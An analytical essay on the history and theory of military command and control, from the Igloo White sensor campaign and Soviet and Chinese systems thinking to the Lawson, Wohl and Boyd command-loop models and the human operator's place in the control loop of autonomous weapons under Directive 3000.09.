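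Analysts still had to separate trucks from false alarms, because wind, thunder and animals, especially frogs, set off the vibration sensors. Staff at the centre's screens could not listen directly to the microphones, but the crews of the larger relay aircraft did. The screen staff therefore had less information than the crews, however well trained they were. Strikes also went through an airborne command post, so the centre did not have sole control of them.

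### What the truck counts measured

The Air Force judged the campaign largely by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged. It reported 6,000 in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Senate staff wrote that the 1970–71 figure greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. They added that most officials, including Air Force officers, took about 30 per cent off the claims, which would reduce the 20,000 to about 14,000. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency took off 75 per cent, which would leave 5,000.

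Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, later partly defended the claims. The Air & Space Forces Association reports that he found a rough match between the number of trucks claimed destroyed and the number North Vietnam imported. He thought this showed that the claims were not absurd, but not that they were true. If the match is real, though, it counts against the campaign, because North Vietnam could replace its trucks about as fast as the Air Force destroyed them.

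The counts are even less useful for judging the sensors, because the published figures do not separate the trucks that sensors found from those that aircrews found themselves. The most effective weapon was the AC-130 gunship, which carried its own sensors and crew and mostly located its own targets.

Part of the trouble was unreliable feedback. Airmen usually did not see what they were bombing, and the sensors could not locate a single truck precisely, so aircraft covered a whole zone with bombs. If a sensor then went silent, the truck might have been wrecked or just parked, or the sensor might have broken. North Vietnamese troops learned to produce false signals with animals, buckets of urine and, by Edwards's account, tape recordings of trucks. Each decoy that worked drew bombs onto empty jungle, and the strike could then be recorded as a success. Daytime reconnaissance flights rarely found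 the wrecks.

The campaign was meant to reduce the troops and supplies reaching South Vietnam, which even an accurate truck count would not have measured. Some routes had no sensors, and North Vietnam was building a mile or two of new road a day. In 1972 its tanks came down the trail undetected and joined a major offensive. Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's official history, concludes that the campaign did no more than inconvenience the enemy. He blames the jungle cover, North Vietnamese resilience and control of the tempo, the limits of the technology and poor information about the trail. The count also left out much of the campaign's expense and its effect on civilians. Edwards estimates that the campaign cost roughly $100,000 or more per truck even on the official figures, when a truck and its load were usually worth a few thousand dollars. He also cites an Air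 Force estimate that American operations along the trail created 13,000 civilian refugees.

### Edwards and Bousquet on closed systems

Edwards sees Igloo White as a small copy of the American approach to the whole war. In his account, Cold War planners imagined the world as a closed system that they could monitor and manage with technology. Computers made central control practical, and they also made it persuasive by producing large quantities of authoritative-looking numbers, such as the truck counts, which served partly as rhetoric.

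In a related argument about what he calls cybernetic warfare, Bousquet says planners hoped that enough information would remove the disorder of battle, so they favoured whatever they could count. Infantry units under pressure to meet targets for enemy dead inflated their figures. American forces in Vietnam had one radio for every 4.5 soldiers, against one for every 38.6 in the Second World War, yet intelligence about the enemy often arrived too late to use. Bousquet draws here on the military historian Martin van Creveld, who described an "information pathology" in which the demand for more numbers reduced certainty.

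The record of Igloo White supports much of this, but SAGE is a harder case. In a passage that Volmar quotes, Edwards writes that SAGE "would not have worked" and was easily jammed, although it succeeded in building up the computer industry and easing public fear. The Sky Shield results support the point about jamming. Volmar corrects some of Edwards's facts and accepts his general criticism, but argues that SAGE grew out of a series of loosely connected decisions by agencies that each had their own problems and favourite solutions. On that view, the Air Force could have ended up with SAGE even if nobody believed that war was calculable.

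Many people at the time did not believe it. Vandenberg expected most bombers to get through, and officials routinely reduced the truck counts. They knew the measurements were poor, but the programmes continued.

The failures on the trail do not show that such loops cannot work. The sensors helped at Khe Sanh, where the defenders had a small area to watch and the enemy had to come to them. Bousquet himself says that centralised control suited the 1991 Gulf War, fought in open desert against an army with a rigid hierarchy of its own. He also accepts that the defeat in Vietnam had many causes, and repeats van Creveld's concession that a war without a front line was very hard to follow without statistics. The evidence fits a narrower conclusion than "closed world" suggests, which is that these systems did best where targets were easy to tell apart from their surroundings and the enemy had little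 chance to adapt.

### Soviet troop control

Russian has one word, *upravlenie*, for steering a machine, managing a factory and directing an army. Translators usually render the military sense as "troop control". The word suited cybernetics, but Soviet publications of the early 1950s condemned it as a bourgeois fraud. Military engineers who needed computers helped make cybernetics acceptable. One of them, Anatoly Kitov, co-wrote an influential defence of it in 1955. He later proposed a national computer network that the armed forces and economic planners would share, but the military leadership rejected it and he lost his post.

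By the 1970s Soviet officers were writing openly about computers in command. The best-known work is *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* (1972) by V. V. Druzhinin, a general, and D. S. Kontorov, an engineer. The US Air Force had it translated. The title reflects a division of labour. A person supplies the concept, the basic idea of how to achieve the aim. A computer works out what the idea requires by following an algorithm, a fixed procedure. The commander then makes the decision and is responsible for it.

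Planning a march takes both calculation and judgement. Suppose a column 10 kilometres long has to drive 60 kilometres at 20 kilometres per hour. Its head arrives after three hours and its tail half an hour later. A computer can do thousands of such calculations and compare the plans that depend on them, but the commander still has to judge whether the enemy has guessed where the attack will come. This division of work also fitted the Soviet principle of one-man command, under which a single officer held both authority and responsibility. It left less discretion to the officers below, who received a decision together with the calculations that supported it.

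Soviet theorists also treated the enemy's decisions as something to control. In the 1960s, the mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed the idea of reflexive control, which means feeding opponents information that leads them to make, apparently freely, the choice you want. North Vietnamese soldiers did much the same when they played truck noises to American sensors.

Soviet commanders took the American ambition seriously despite the result in Laos. They described their own "reconnaissance-strike complexes", which would join sensors, computers and long-range weapons. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, warned that such systems were bringing the effect of conventional weapons close to that of weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union never fought the large European war for which it designed its automated command systems, so nobody knows how well the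 division between algorithm and commander would have worked in one.

### Qian Xuesen and Chinese systems thinking

China's tradition begins with Qian Xuesen, an engineer who trained in the United States and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist ties and withdrew his security clearance. He wrote *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) while they restricted his movements, and left for China in 1955.

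Qian's book turns Wiener's broad science into methods for designing controlled and guided systems. It covers problems such as delay and noise, as well as the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's work on machines that find their own stability. The last chapter deals with getting reliable results from unreliable parts, a problem that SAGE's designers addressed by installing a second computer.

In China, Qian became a leader of the missile programme, where a central design department was responsible for the weapon as a whole while other institutes developed its parts. In 1978 he and two colleagues proposed using the same "systems engineering" to manage organisations of every kind. He later promoted it for military planning, treating an army as something to design as a whole, much like a missile.

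Qian later moved away from the idea that a model could capture everything. In 1990 he and two co-authors wrote about "open complex giant systems", such as societies, which have too many kinds of parts and too much exchange with their surroundings for ordinary control theory to handle. Their method, nearly the opposite of the closed system that Edwards describes, was to have experts form a judgement, test it against computer models and data, and revise it, with people leading and machines assisting.

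Chinese doctrine still uses the language of systems. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), Jeffrey Engstrom's RAND study of Chinese military writing, explains that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sees war as a contest between opposing systems. The PLA aims to paralyse the enemy's system by cutting its flow of information, striking its key parts and slowing its feedback loop of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation. Qian's influence only partly explains this approach, since Chinese officers also closely studied the American campaigns of the 1990s.

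In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligentised" war, in which artificial intelligence is central, was on the horizon. Chinese writers disagree about how much such war will leave to commanders. Many keep Qian's arrangement, in which people set the aim and machines help them reach it. But Elsa Kania, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human decisions, which would remove people from parts of the loop. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its forces have yet to try either arrangement against an enemy as inventive as the North Vietnamese on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

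## Formal models of the command loop

Around 1980, three Americans each described command as a short cycle of steps. Joel Lawson worked at the Naval Electronic Systems Command, Joseph Wohl analysed decision-making in Air Force and Navy command systems, and John Boyd was a retired fighter pilot who lectured on strategy. Their cycles look similar, but they differ in how much they depend on what the commander has learned beforehand.

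An invented battle illustrates the difference. A battalion has to hold two bridges. One company guards each bridge, and a third waits between them in reserve. Before dawn, scouts report 30 enemy vehicles driving towards the north bridge with their headlights on. The column is a decoy, and the main force is waiting in a wood near the south bridge. The reserve can reach either bridge in half an hour, but if it goes to the wrong one, it will not reach the other in time.

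### Lawson: sense, process, compare, decide, act

Lawson (1981), in *Command control as a process*, described command and control as a process for controlling a geographic area, such as the ground around a bridge. His model has five functions: sense, process, compare, decide and act. Orr (1983) goes through them in *Combat Operations C3I*, a study for the US Air Force.

Sensing covers everything that gathers data, here the scouts. In the process box, the staff interpret the data with help from outside information, such as files on how enemy units usually look. They then compare this picture with a desired state set by a higher headquarters. Brigade wants both bridges held, but a single company at the north bridge is facing 30 vehicles. The commander decides how to close that gap and orders the reserve north. In the last box, act, the reserve moves and changes the situation, and the scouts'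 next report starts the cycle again.

A thermostat goes through the same steps as the command loop. The headlights affect the result only if the staff already have a pattern on file for decoys. Without one, the staff can carry out every step correctly and still send the reserve to the wrong bridge.

In a second version, Lawson added a separate intelligence process that produced forecasts, but he wanted commanders to use them only in the decide box. According to Orr, Lawson feared that using them elsewhere would make the system unstable. If the staff drew the enemy's predicted position on the map as if scouts had seen the enemy there, the commander would react to the prediction, the enemy would react to the commander, and the next forecast might largely reflect the commander's own moves. Orr doubted that the restriction was practical, because where forces could be in an hour may matter more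 than where they are now.

### Wohl: stimulus, hypothesis, option, response

Wohl's model is known as SHOR, after its four steps. *Modeling Human Decision Processes in Command and Control* (Wohl, Entin and Eterno, 1983) traces it to the stimulus-response principle of behavioural psychology. Wohl added two steps between stimulus and response, one for working out what is happening and one for working out what to do.

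The stimulus is the scouts' report, once someone has filtered and displayed it. The commander then hypothesizes that this is either the main attack or a decoy. Each hypothesis gives the commander something to check, such as whether anyone is in the wood near the south bridge. The options are to send the reserve north, send it south or wait for a patrol to look. The response is an order specifying who does what, when, where and how.

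Wohl and his colleagues turned the hypothesis step into mathematics. In their version, each hypothesis is a small model that predicts what the sensors should report. A hypothesis gains probability when its predictions fit the reports better than those of its rivals, according to Bayes' theorem. Suppose the commander begins by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, and believes that a decoy would show its lights six times in ten and a real attack once in ten. Then

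P(decoy | lights) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86

The 0.6 and the 0.1 are inputs to the formula and have to come from what Wohl and colleagues call the mental model, a person's internal picture of how the situation works, which they refine through learning and experience. An officer who has never encountered a decoy may not consider that hypothesis, and will then be certain of the wrong one.

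The three researchers did not expect people to calculate like this, because experiments had shown that people do not revise their estimates strictly by Bayes' theorem. The general approach was to work out the best possible answer and then add human limits as constraints, including delays, random error and a short-term memory of about seven items. They thought that a commander could seriously consider only two or three hypotheses at once, and that a long list could therefore be as harmful as having no list.

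### Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act

Boyd's cycle is usually called the OODA loop. *Boyd's OODA Loop*, Air University's corrected print of his full diagram, lists cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis in the orientation box. It also labels decision "hypothesis" and action "test", so each pass through the loop resembles an experiment.

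Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation back to observation and forward to action. The backward arrow means that what people already know affects what they notice. An officer who has been fooled by a decoy in training may notice the headlights at once, while a newcomer reads the same report and remembers only the number of vehicles. The forward arrow skips the decision box, so the experienced officer may keep the reserve where it is without weighing a list of options.

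In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of his briefings, Boyd (2018) calls orientation the most important part of the loop because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He wanted leaders and subordinates to train together in many different situations so that they would interpret events similarly and need fewer explicit orders. In the bridge example, the company commander in the south might send a patrol into the wood without waiting for instructions. Orientation can also be wrong, as when an officer who has seen too many decoys dismisses a real attack.

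| In the bridge example | Lawson | Wohl | Boyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts report the column | Sense | Stimulus | Observe |
| Staff work out what it means | Process | Hypothesis | Orient |
| Staff check it against the mission | Compare | Option | Orient and decide |
| Commander chooses a move | Decide | Option | Decide, or straight from orient to act |
| Reserve moves or stays | Act | Response | Act |
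| What could expose the decoy | A stored pattern | A rival hypothesis | Experience of decoys |

All three are ways of organising thought about command, and little data supports any of them. Crumley and Sherman (1990) reviewed 66 reports and documents for the US Army Research Institute in *Review of Command and Control Models and Theory* and concluded that no existing model was well enough developed or supported to use for prediction or analysis.

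Olmstead and his co-workers studied how well command groups did their work. In a 1978 study at battalion level, ratings of the groups' competence correlated with battle results at 0.63 and 0.67, which accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation. The ratings covered skills such as gathering information, anticipating problems and adjusting plans in time. They were subjective, and a correlation does not show that good staff work caused the better results, but the study at least compared what command groups did with how their battles turned out.

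### How Boyd's loop became a race

INFORMS (2010), the American society for operations research, complains that people often reduce Boyd's work to the idea that the side with the shorter loop always wins. That version is older than the full diagram, which has orientation at its centre and which Boyd first sketched in June 1995. In 1983 Orr drew the loop as four boxes and an environment, and quoted the journalist James Fallows as writing that the side completing its cycles more quickly would ultimately prevail. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, an article on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's ideas, describes a 1989 company briefing that showed the loop as four words in a circle.

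Boyd already ranked orientation first in the 1987 version of his briefings, where he also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion and finally to chaos. People still had good reason to associate him with speed, because his briefings recommend operating inside the enemy's loop and include a German general's maxim that each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage.

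In *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model*, written for Canada's defence research agency, Bryant argues that the OODA loop is an outdated model of human thinking. He would replace it with a cycle of critique, explore, compare and adapt, built around two mental pictures, one based on the plan and one of the current battlefield. His model differs more from the simple circle of observe, orient, decide and act than from Boyd's own diagram, which also centres on what the commander already believes.

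A fast loop can help the enemy. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a hypothetical side with slower loops that can follow its opponent's thinking and so keeps the initiative. The example is artificial, since it assumes that one side has the better orientation, but it fits the case of the bridges well. If the enemy knows that the battalion sends its reserve towards any column it sees, a quick decision helps the enemy, because a reserve that leaves within five minutes has gone before a patrol can report on the wood.

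### Reacting quickly to old reports

Speed can also do harm when nobody is being deceived. Suppose a commander has to bring a sector up to strength and sends tanks at a rate proportional to the reported shortage. In symbols:

dE/dt = −k × E(t − τ)

E is the shortage, k is the gain (how strongly the commander reacts), and τ is the total delay from counting the tanks to the arrival of reinforcements. The same loop describes a gunner tracking a target, so in both cases the swings grow once k × τ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57.

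Suppose a sector is 20 tanks short and reports arrive two hours late. One commander sends tanks at an hourly rate of half the reported shortage, so k is 0.5 and the product of k and the delay is 1. The sector ends up with 10 tanks too many, then about 5 too few, and gradually settles. A more energetic commander sends tanks at an hourly rate equal to the whole reported shortage, which raises the product to 2. The sector then has 30 too many, then about 42 too few, and the swings keep growing because the commander is reacting too strongly to old reports. Cutting the delay to one hour would bring the product back to 1 and let the sector settle even at this higher rate.

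The equation is only an illustration and has not been tested as a model of war. Real commanders move whole units, face enemies who respond, and would probably notice the problem by the second swing. They would also count the tanks already on the road. Doing so forecasts that the tanks will arrive, and it would steady the loop as long as they did. Lawson's worry about instability therefore applies more to bad forecasts than to forecasts in general.

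### Ashby's law and the crew with four drills

Boyd wanted variety as well as speed, because a force with only one way of acting is predictable and cannot cope with surprises. Ashby, the psychiatrist whose work Qian used, had already quantified this in his law of requisite variety. The law sets a minimum on how varied the outcomes will be when a controller has fewer responses than there are disturbances.

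Suppose an air defence crew knows four drills and may face 16 equally likely situations, and that under any one drill, each situation leads to a different outcome. Each drill can then produce any given outcome, including the one the crew wants, in at most one situation, so the four drills together can produce it in at most four. The 16 situations must therefore lead to at least four different outcomes.

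Engineers often count variety in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Sixteen situations are 4 bits and four drills are 2 bits, so

variety of outcomes ≥ 4 bits − 2 bits = 2 bits

Two bits correspond to four possible outcomes. If only one is acceptable, the crew will achieve it at most a quarter of the time, even if they practise the four drills until they are twice as fast.

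The crew could learn 12 more drills, or it could learn to build responses from parts. A crew that can combine any of four sensor settings with any of four ways of firing has 16 responses after learning only eight things. It also has to recognise the situation, because if each situation needs a different response, choosing among the 16 at random works no better than always using the same drill.

Wohl and colleagues use the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between rule-based behaviour, in which people follow a procedure, and knowledge-based behaviour, in which they work out a suitable procedure from what they know. A crew trained only in drills depends on whoever wrote the rules having foreseen the situation. Critics later made a similar complaint about the training of Patriot crews.

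Drills can still be useful despite the arithmetic, because one drill can deal with many situations, contrary to the assumption in the example. Taking cover, for instance, works against shells from almost any direction. Some disturbances need no response because armour or a trench absorbs them. *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The number of drills a crew knows is therefore a poor measure of its ability unless someone has also worked out how many situations need different treatment.

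### Do the models themselves cause de-skilling?

Some critics suspect that treating operators as components, as cybernetic models do, makes them worse at their work. Wohl and colleagues chose the parts of their mathematical model for their input-output behaviour, not for any resemblance to how the mind works. The model therefore treats an officer with 20 years' experience and a computer with a table of warning signs as equivalent if both identify a decoy. If the army then gives the job to the computer, later officers will miss the practice of doing it. The model has no term for that practice, so a designer who relies on it may overlook the loss.

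Wohl (1981) argued in *Force Management Decision Requirements for Air Force Tactical Command and Control* that modern weapons and sensors produced information so quickly that commanders needed "selective but extensive" automation to keep up. If software filters reports and proposes hypotheses, commanders may get less of the experience that refines their mental models.

Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote Wiener's warning about organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings. His objection is moral and would stand even if those people kept all their skills. Boyd addressed ability more directly when he wrote that command and control was a top-down, mechanical mentality that stifled people's natural capacity to deal with uncertainty and change. But one of his examples was the Battle of the Somme in 1916, about three decades before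 Wiener named cybernetics, so rigid command evidently did not depend on cybernetic models.

Boyd's own loop is the best counterexample to the charge. It includes feedback, but it also puts previous experience at its centre and comes with a training method. A defender of the charge could reply that Boyd does not count, since Bousquet places him outside cybernetic warfare, in a later way of thinking that drew on chaos theory and complexity science. Boyd still shows that a model can describe command as a loop without leaving out what people learn. Wohl's model also leaves some room for learning, because it gives experts richer mental models than novices, but it does not explain how someone acquires or loses that knowledge.

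The same engineering tradition also produced much of the research on operators' limitations, including the wartime experiments on practice and tracking that followed Hazen's proposal. Wohl and his colleagues wanted to identify commanders' limitations so that designers could build aids to address them, and they wrote that training and well-designed displays could reduce errors in detecting signals. An aid may still deprive its user of practice, but researchers who saw people only as interchangeable parts would have had little reason to study training.

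These models reached the people who wrote doctrine. Crumley and Sherman found that the command and control community widely accepted them, and they describe a 1987 US Army paper that compared command to the human body, with senses, a brain and muscles. The models therefore plausibly had some influence on job design. But to show that the models themselves reduce skill, researchers would have to compare units that had the same equipment and amount of practice but had learned different models. None of these works includes such a comparison.

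The way armies divide up the work is a more likely cause of de-skilling than the models are. Lawson's five-box model describes a large staff with paper maps and one officer watching a computer equally well. But the staff interpret reports and compare them with the plan every day, while the officer may do neither until the computer fails.

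## Where the operator stands in a weapon's control loop

When a computer sorts the reports and proposes the moves, the person in charge exercises what engineers call supervisory control. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes a supervisor as someone who intermittently receives feedback from a computer and gives it commands while the computer runs the task. A weapon's supervisor may have to approve every shot, or may only be able to stop one. Designers usually describe this difference by the person's position in the control loop.

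### Four positions

Under manual control, a person aims and fires, perhaps with powered equipment. With a person in the loop, the machine may find the target and aim at it, but the weapon cannot engage until the person approves. With a person on the loop, the weapon engages unless the person stops it. In the fourth position, nobody can intervene, because the designers provided no means of doing so, the radio link has failed, or there isn't time.

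The middle two differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If she is busy with another screen, an attack goes ahead when she is on the loop but not when she is in it.

"Out of the loop" often refers to the fourth position. Psychologists also use the term for an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing, which can happen even to someone who approves every shot.

Gun crews have never been able to recall a shell, but they choose where to send it. The newer problem is a machine that chooses its target after people can no longer stop it. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024. People chose the area and the moment of launch but not which soldiers to attack, because AI identified the targets.

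The same weapon can give its operator different positions in the control loop. The Patriot air defence system has one mode in which an operator must approve each launch and another in which the operator can only veto it. The radar, the missiles and the crew's training are the same in both modes, but if the crew hesitates, the system holds fire in the first and launches in the second.

With other weapons, the operator's place in the control loop changes during flight. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers that distance in 20 seconds. A pilot who has flown the drone by hand until then and chosen the target may be unable to call off the attack if jamming has cut the link. Whether a weapon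 has a "human in the loop" therefore depends on its mode at a given moment.

### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 the American engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea robots, divided the range between person and machine into ten levels. In summary, they are:

| Level | What the computer does | Person's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual control |
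| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | No intervention |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | No intervention |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | No intervention |
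| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No intervention |

At level 7 the operator cannot stop the first shot, but may learn of it soon enough to prevent the second. Cummings and colleagues place real interaction between person and machine at levels 2 to 6.

The scale gives a whole job one number, even though software may do nearly all of one part and very little of another. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed splitting the job into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting) and giving each its own level of automation.

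Suppose drones over a valley record 2,000 objects in an hour. Software discards 1,900 as irrelevant, labels the other 100 as probable military vehicles, ranks them and sends the top 20 to an officer. She studies each picture for two minutes, rejects two and approves 18 strikes. No weapon fires without her approval, so the system as a whole is at level 5 on a single automation scale. But gathering and analysis are near the top of the scale, because she never learns what the software discarded.

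The operator can catch some errors. If one of the 20 pictures clearly shows a bus, she can reject it. But if the software has dropped a parked ambulance from the display as irrelevant, she will weigh the danger to bystanders without knowing that the ambulance is there. Two minutes of careful thought will not help, because the software removed that information two stages earlier.

Decision-support systems sort information or recommend targets and leave the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places these systems' main contribution in the observe and orient phases of Boyd's loop, followed by ranking the options for the decide phase. An officer who keeps only the decision has therefore handed over much of the orientation, which Boyd considered the most important phase.

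Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that software that filters and ranks information can turn a decision-maker into a supervisor, who keeps the authority to decide while the software narrows what she considers. They also worry that if the same data system recommends a strike and reports the results, commanders may infer success without observing it. The American truck counts on the Ho Chi Minh Trail had a similar weakness.

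Showing the officer everything isn't an easy remedy. Cummings and colleagues describe how military personnel tried two displays for matching missiles to missions. The users generally agreed that the detailed display created too much work. A more graphical display, with a search program that narrowed the choices, gave them too little detail to understand the problem fully. The results were preliminary, but most designers who filter information for a busy operator will face the same trade-off.

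### How many seconds a person gets

The time available may rule out some positions altogether. Suppose a ship's radar first sees an incoming missile at 20 kilometres, and the missile flies at 300 metres per second. It will arrive in 67 seconds. The system takes 15 seconds to classify it, and an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach it. The time left for a person is

t = R / v − t_c − t_f = 20,000 / 300 − 15 − 20 ≈ 32 seconds

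Here R is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, v is the missile's speed, t_c is the classification time and t_f is the interceptor's flight time. Thirty-two seconds may be enough to judge one missile, but an operator who has to judge eight arriving together has only 4 seconds for each.

Even this overstates the time available, because it assumes the interceptor meets the missile just as it reaches the ship. Stopping it 3 kilometres away removes another 10 seconds and leaves less than 3 seconds per missile.

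Designers can sometimes give the operator more time without changing the operator's place in the loop. A radar that detected the missiles at 40 kilometres would raise the time available from 32 seconds to 98, or about 12 for each missile. A second operator would double the time for each. But even removing the operator would not save the ship from a missile flying at 900 metres per second, because it covers 20 kilometres in 22 seconds and the equipment alone needs 35.

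Moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop doesn't give her more time either. She still has to look at all eight objects to find out whether any of them is a friendly aircraft. If she checks only five, a system that needs her approval lets the other three through, while a system that gives her a veto fires at all three.

Which of these does less harm depends on what is in the sky. Let q be the chance that an unexamined object is a friendly aircraft, F the harm of shooting one down and H the harm of letting a missile hit. If interceptors never miss, firing by default does less expected harm when

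q × F < (1 − q) × H

If shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as being hit by a missile, firing by default is justified only when q, the probability that the target is friendly, is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. It may well be that low in the middle of a raid. An hour later, when friendly aircraft are returning, q may be much higher, and a crew that has not changed the switch is then using the wrong default.

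Wiener described the general problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He argued that people's criticism of a machine they had built might come long after it could do any good, although they often assumed they could always correct the machine. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before she can react. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he concluded, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

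In the missile raid, part of that purpose is a rule that engineers wrote months earlier, such as one that identifies a missile by its speed and angle of descent. The engineers had plenty of time to test the rule but could not know what would be flying that day. The operator, who can see what is flying, has 4 seconds to notice that the rule doesn't fit.

### Why armed forces move people outward, and what it costs

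Saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more weapons than defenders can deal with one at a time, are becoming more common. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles in Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities in October 2025.

Jamming is another reason, because most drones need a continuous radio link to their operator and crash or drift off course if the enemy cuts it. According to CSIS, a small attack drone also typically needs a team of three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. An army that wants to fly many more drones than it has teams must let each person supervise several. CSIS adds that moving people away from the front keeps them alive.

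American doctrine now anticipates such a move. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, predicts a change from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told reporters that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the official was describing current practice, which doesn't contradict the doctrine's predictions.

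These arguments justify different amounts of automation. The loss of a drone's link justifies letting it navigate and home in on the target its pilot has already chosen, but not letting it choose another. The argument from saturation is most convincing for a ship or base shooting at incoming missiles, where the targets are objects rather than people and the area is small. It is much weaker for an attack on a town, where the attacker can usually wait.

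The case against autonomous weapons begins with the fact that the person who activates one may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The laws of war still require the people conducting an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and those judgements depend on circumstances that may change after launch.

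An enemy can also exploit a predictable machine. The American senator Ruben Gallego warned in a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians, so that allied countries would stop letting American forces use their bases and airspace (Gallego, 2026).

There is also a limit to how much one person can supervise. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles at once. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace. Studies of air traffic control found a similar limit of about 16 aircraft. The number will vary with the task, but it limits how far staff can be cut if operators are to supervise the weapons in practice.

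According to Cummings and colleagues, too little automation can overload operators with routine work and make results inconsistent, while too much can weaken their skills, leave them unaware of the situation, and make it slow and difficult to diagnose a failure and take over. An operator placed on the loop as a safeguard against rare failures may therefore be badly prepared for them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

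The main American policy on these questions is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review after that. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which covers talks in Geneva that month, still cites the January 2023 version.

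That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require a person in the loop. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". Reviewers look for that judgement both when an attack is planned and when the weapon is used, so a commander could exercise it before launch. The directive does not mandate human involvement in every engagement by AI-based systems, although Annett and Giordano write that it does.

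Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular column of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent to destroy a column its operator has selected is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous.

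On these definitions, a drone that homes in on its pilot's chosen target for the last 500 metres is semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. The swarm near Bakhmut would count as autonomous, as would a weapon with a person on the loop, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". Such a weapon must let operators step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive sets no minimum time for them to intervene.

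Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or prompt the operator for further input. They also check plans for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Before fielding, they check that trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off.

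This senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons. It also does not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks, provided they target only objects, not people. This second exemption covers the kind of defence that leaves the least time to respond. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

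Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten military AI projects by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey concerned a separate set of guidelines, and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the directive also requires monitoring before an autonomous weapon can pass its second senior review.

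International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so the directive's terms are not an international standard. Even within a single paper, the terms can be used loosely. One CSIS paper states both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

### What "meaningful human control" adds

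Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It has no agreed definition, but the basic idea is that a person's approval counts only if she has enough information and time, and a real chance to refuse. Supporters often add limits on the weapon's targets, search area and operating time.

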